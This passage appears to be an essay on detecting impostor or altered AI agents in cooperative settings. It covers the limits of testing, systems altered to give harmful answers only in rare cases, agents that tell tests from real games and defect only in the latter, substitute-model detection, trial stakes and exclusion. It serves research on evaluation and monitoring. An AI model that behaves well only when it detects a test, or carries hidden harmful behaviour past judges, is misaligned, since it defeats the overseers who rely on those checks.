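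More tests help only if some of them include the situation that matters. If that situation makes up 1% of the cases the tests are drawn from, ten random tests have about a 10% chance of including it, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the outputs of a system and an altered version of it differ by an average of ε per test, *N* tests can make a judge at most *N*ε more likely to flag the altered version than the original, so no number of tests can distinguish them if ε is zero.

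Su and colleagues also altered a system so that it made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary test but gave harmful answers in 81% of 58 special cases.

A better judge cannot detect a difference that the tests don't reveal. But the paper's title overstates its results. A rule-based scorer passed 89% of outputs from altered systems, and the stronger judge, the language model GPT-5-nano, passed 94%. GPT-5-nano also passed more outputs from the unaltered system, 99.7% against 97.6%. Under the equal-width assumption, *d* was about 0.8 for the scorer and 1.2 for GPT-5-nano, so the stronger judge was more tolerant but discriminated slightly better.

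A similarity test can exclude impostors by comparing how two agents would act in the game at hand. An agent that would defect is then dissimilar to the cooperators by definition. It can look similar only by cooperating, in which case it is no longer an impostor, so similarity works much like an index signal. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* defines similarity this way, as how alike two policies are in making the present decision.

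The paper contrasts this with *tags*, labels that agents can choose independently of their policies. If two agents see only each other's tags, both defect in every equilibrium of the one-shot game. Evolving populations can still sustain some cooperation. Agents that share a tag may happen to cooperate with one another and spread, until defectors with the same tag take over. By then, another group of cooperators may have formed around a different tag. Rare egg signatures have a similar temporary advantage.

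Testing the actual decision is difficult, because an agent that can tell a test from a real game can cooperate in the test and defect in the game. Many tests are easy to spot. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of test questions of four common kinds and mistook 1% of real user requests for tests. Cryptographic proof of which code is running could show that the agent in the game is the one that took the test, but a check for exact identity also rejects harmless updates. In an experiment by Su and colleagues, rewording a system's instructions made the system fail such a check, although all its decisions stayed the same.

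### Better tests, and what they do to unusual agents

Varied tests make narrow imitation less useful, and secret tests are harder to train against. But a more varied test also gives an honest agent more chances to differ for harmless reasons, and if the test is secret, the agent cannot find out what to change.

A short random test also makes the result depend more on luck. Suppose an honest agent agrees with the cooperators 90% of the time, and the threshold is 85%. It will fail a 20-question test about 13% of the time, but a 200-question test only about 1% of the time. A typical agent that agrees 99% of the time will hardly ever fail either test, so nearly all the harm from shortening the test falls on unusual agents.

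Several independent checks are harder for an impostor to pass than one. Zhang and colleagues also tuned models to pass all three of their checks at once. The table multiplies the separate pass rates, which assumes the checks are independent.

| Family | Impostor passes all three | Genuine strong model passes all three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8% | 91% |
| Qwen2 | 12% | 77% |
| Phi-3 | 21% | 68% |

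These impostors passed 77% to 86% of the time when tested only on the identity questions. The extra checks would stop most of them but also turn away up to a third of genuine models. Combining the results into one score would usually reject fewer genuine models.

Cooperators also need to protect the examples they compare others with. If an agent updates its template from every partner it accepts, impostors can gradually shift the template towards themselves, just as cuckoo eggs can shift a host's template. Updating it only from verified cooperators prevents this, but a template built from typical cooperators will make unusual ones look suspicious, and they will never get the chance to widen it. Including some verified but unusual agents would reduce this second problem.

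A fixed set of examples can become misleading even if nobody has tampered with it. Tian set thresholds using new conversations and applied them to long ones, where a model's answers tend to drift. One test based on random-number questions then flagged a genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long sessions and a genuine Gemma model in all of them. Tian then sent the same conversation to the official model several times and compared the suspect reply with those answers. This reduced false alarms to 5.6% and caught 81% of substitutes after four checked replies. It works because the conversation affects both sides of the comparison equally, but it requires access to a model known to be genuine.

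### Small stakes and exclusion

Agents that meet more than once can start with small stakes. Suppose G is 3, the first game has a tenth of the usual payoffs, and a full-sized game follows only if both agents cooperate. The cooperator loses only 0.1 to an impostor that defects at once, and gains 2.2 over the two games with a genuine partner. Accepting newcomers would then be worthwhile even if up to 96% of them were impostors. But a patient impostor will cooperate in the small game and defect in the large one. If all impostors do this, the limit falls to 73%, not much higher than the 67% without a trial.

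A small first game delays most of the benefit of cooperation for an honest newcomer. It can still be better for unusual agents than a strict similarity test, because it lets them show that they cooperate even if they look different.

Excluding defectors gives patient impostors a reason to keep cooperating. Suppose that after each game there is a probability *w* of another with the same stakes, and that an excluded agent earns 1 per game from then on. Defecting gains 1 immediately but loses G − 1 in every later game. Continuing to cooperate is at least as good if

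w ≥ 1/G

With G at 3, a one-in-three chance of another game is enough. If the stakes double each time, a one-in-six chance is enough, but the last and largest game remains tempting. Exclusion also fails if an agent can easily return under a new name.

Some language-model agents already withdraw cooperation after a betrayal. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), groups of agents played a stag hunt, a game with a safe option and a cooperative option that pays well only if others also choose it. One agent promised to cooperate and then did not. Model families that mostly stopped cooperating for good after the first betrayal earned 2.42 per round, while those that mostly kept trying earned 0.45. The families differ in many other ways, so the gap may not be due to this behaviour alone. Agents that stopped cooperating also withdrew from the honest members of their group, which is a cruder response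 than excluding only the betrayer.

Le Mercier and colleagues tested exclusion by having a separate small model read the chess discussions and silently remove any agent it rated more than 50% likely to be an impostor. Although these impostors' strategies were new to it, the model removed the impostor in 89% of games and only one honest agent across all games. The team's median final advantage rose from −2.8 pawns to +2.6, slightly above the +2.0 of a team with no impostor.

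Asking the agents to watch one another worked less well. A warning that one of them might be an impostor helped when there was one, but when there was none it reduced the team's advantage from 2.0 pawns to 0.5. When an honest agent was bad at chess, the others tended to accuse it. In another version, the agents saw a report that correctly cleared all their teammates. Honest agents that had backed the best move against the majority then gave in 85% of the time, compared with 31% without the report. Some had taken the report as a sign that the majority was competent.

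Agents can also share warnings. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) kept a trust level for each contact, and when one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for paid work, the others received a warning. Sharing warnings saves each agent from having to discover the same fraud itself, but a mistaken warning could cut an honest agent off from everyone at once.

Permanent exclusion is harsh on honest agents that make occasional errors. An agent that defects by accident in 1% of its games has a 63% chance of exclusion within 100 games. If the cooperators forgive one defection, that chance falls to 26%, but each impostor can exploit them twice.
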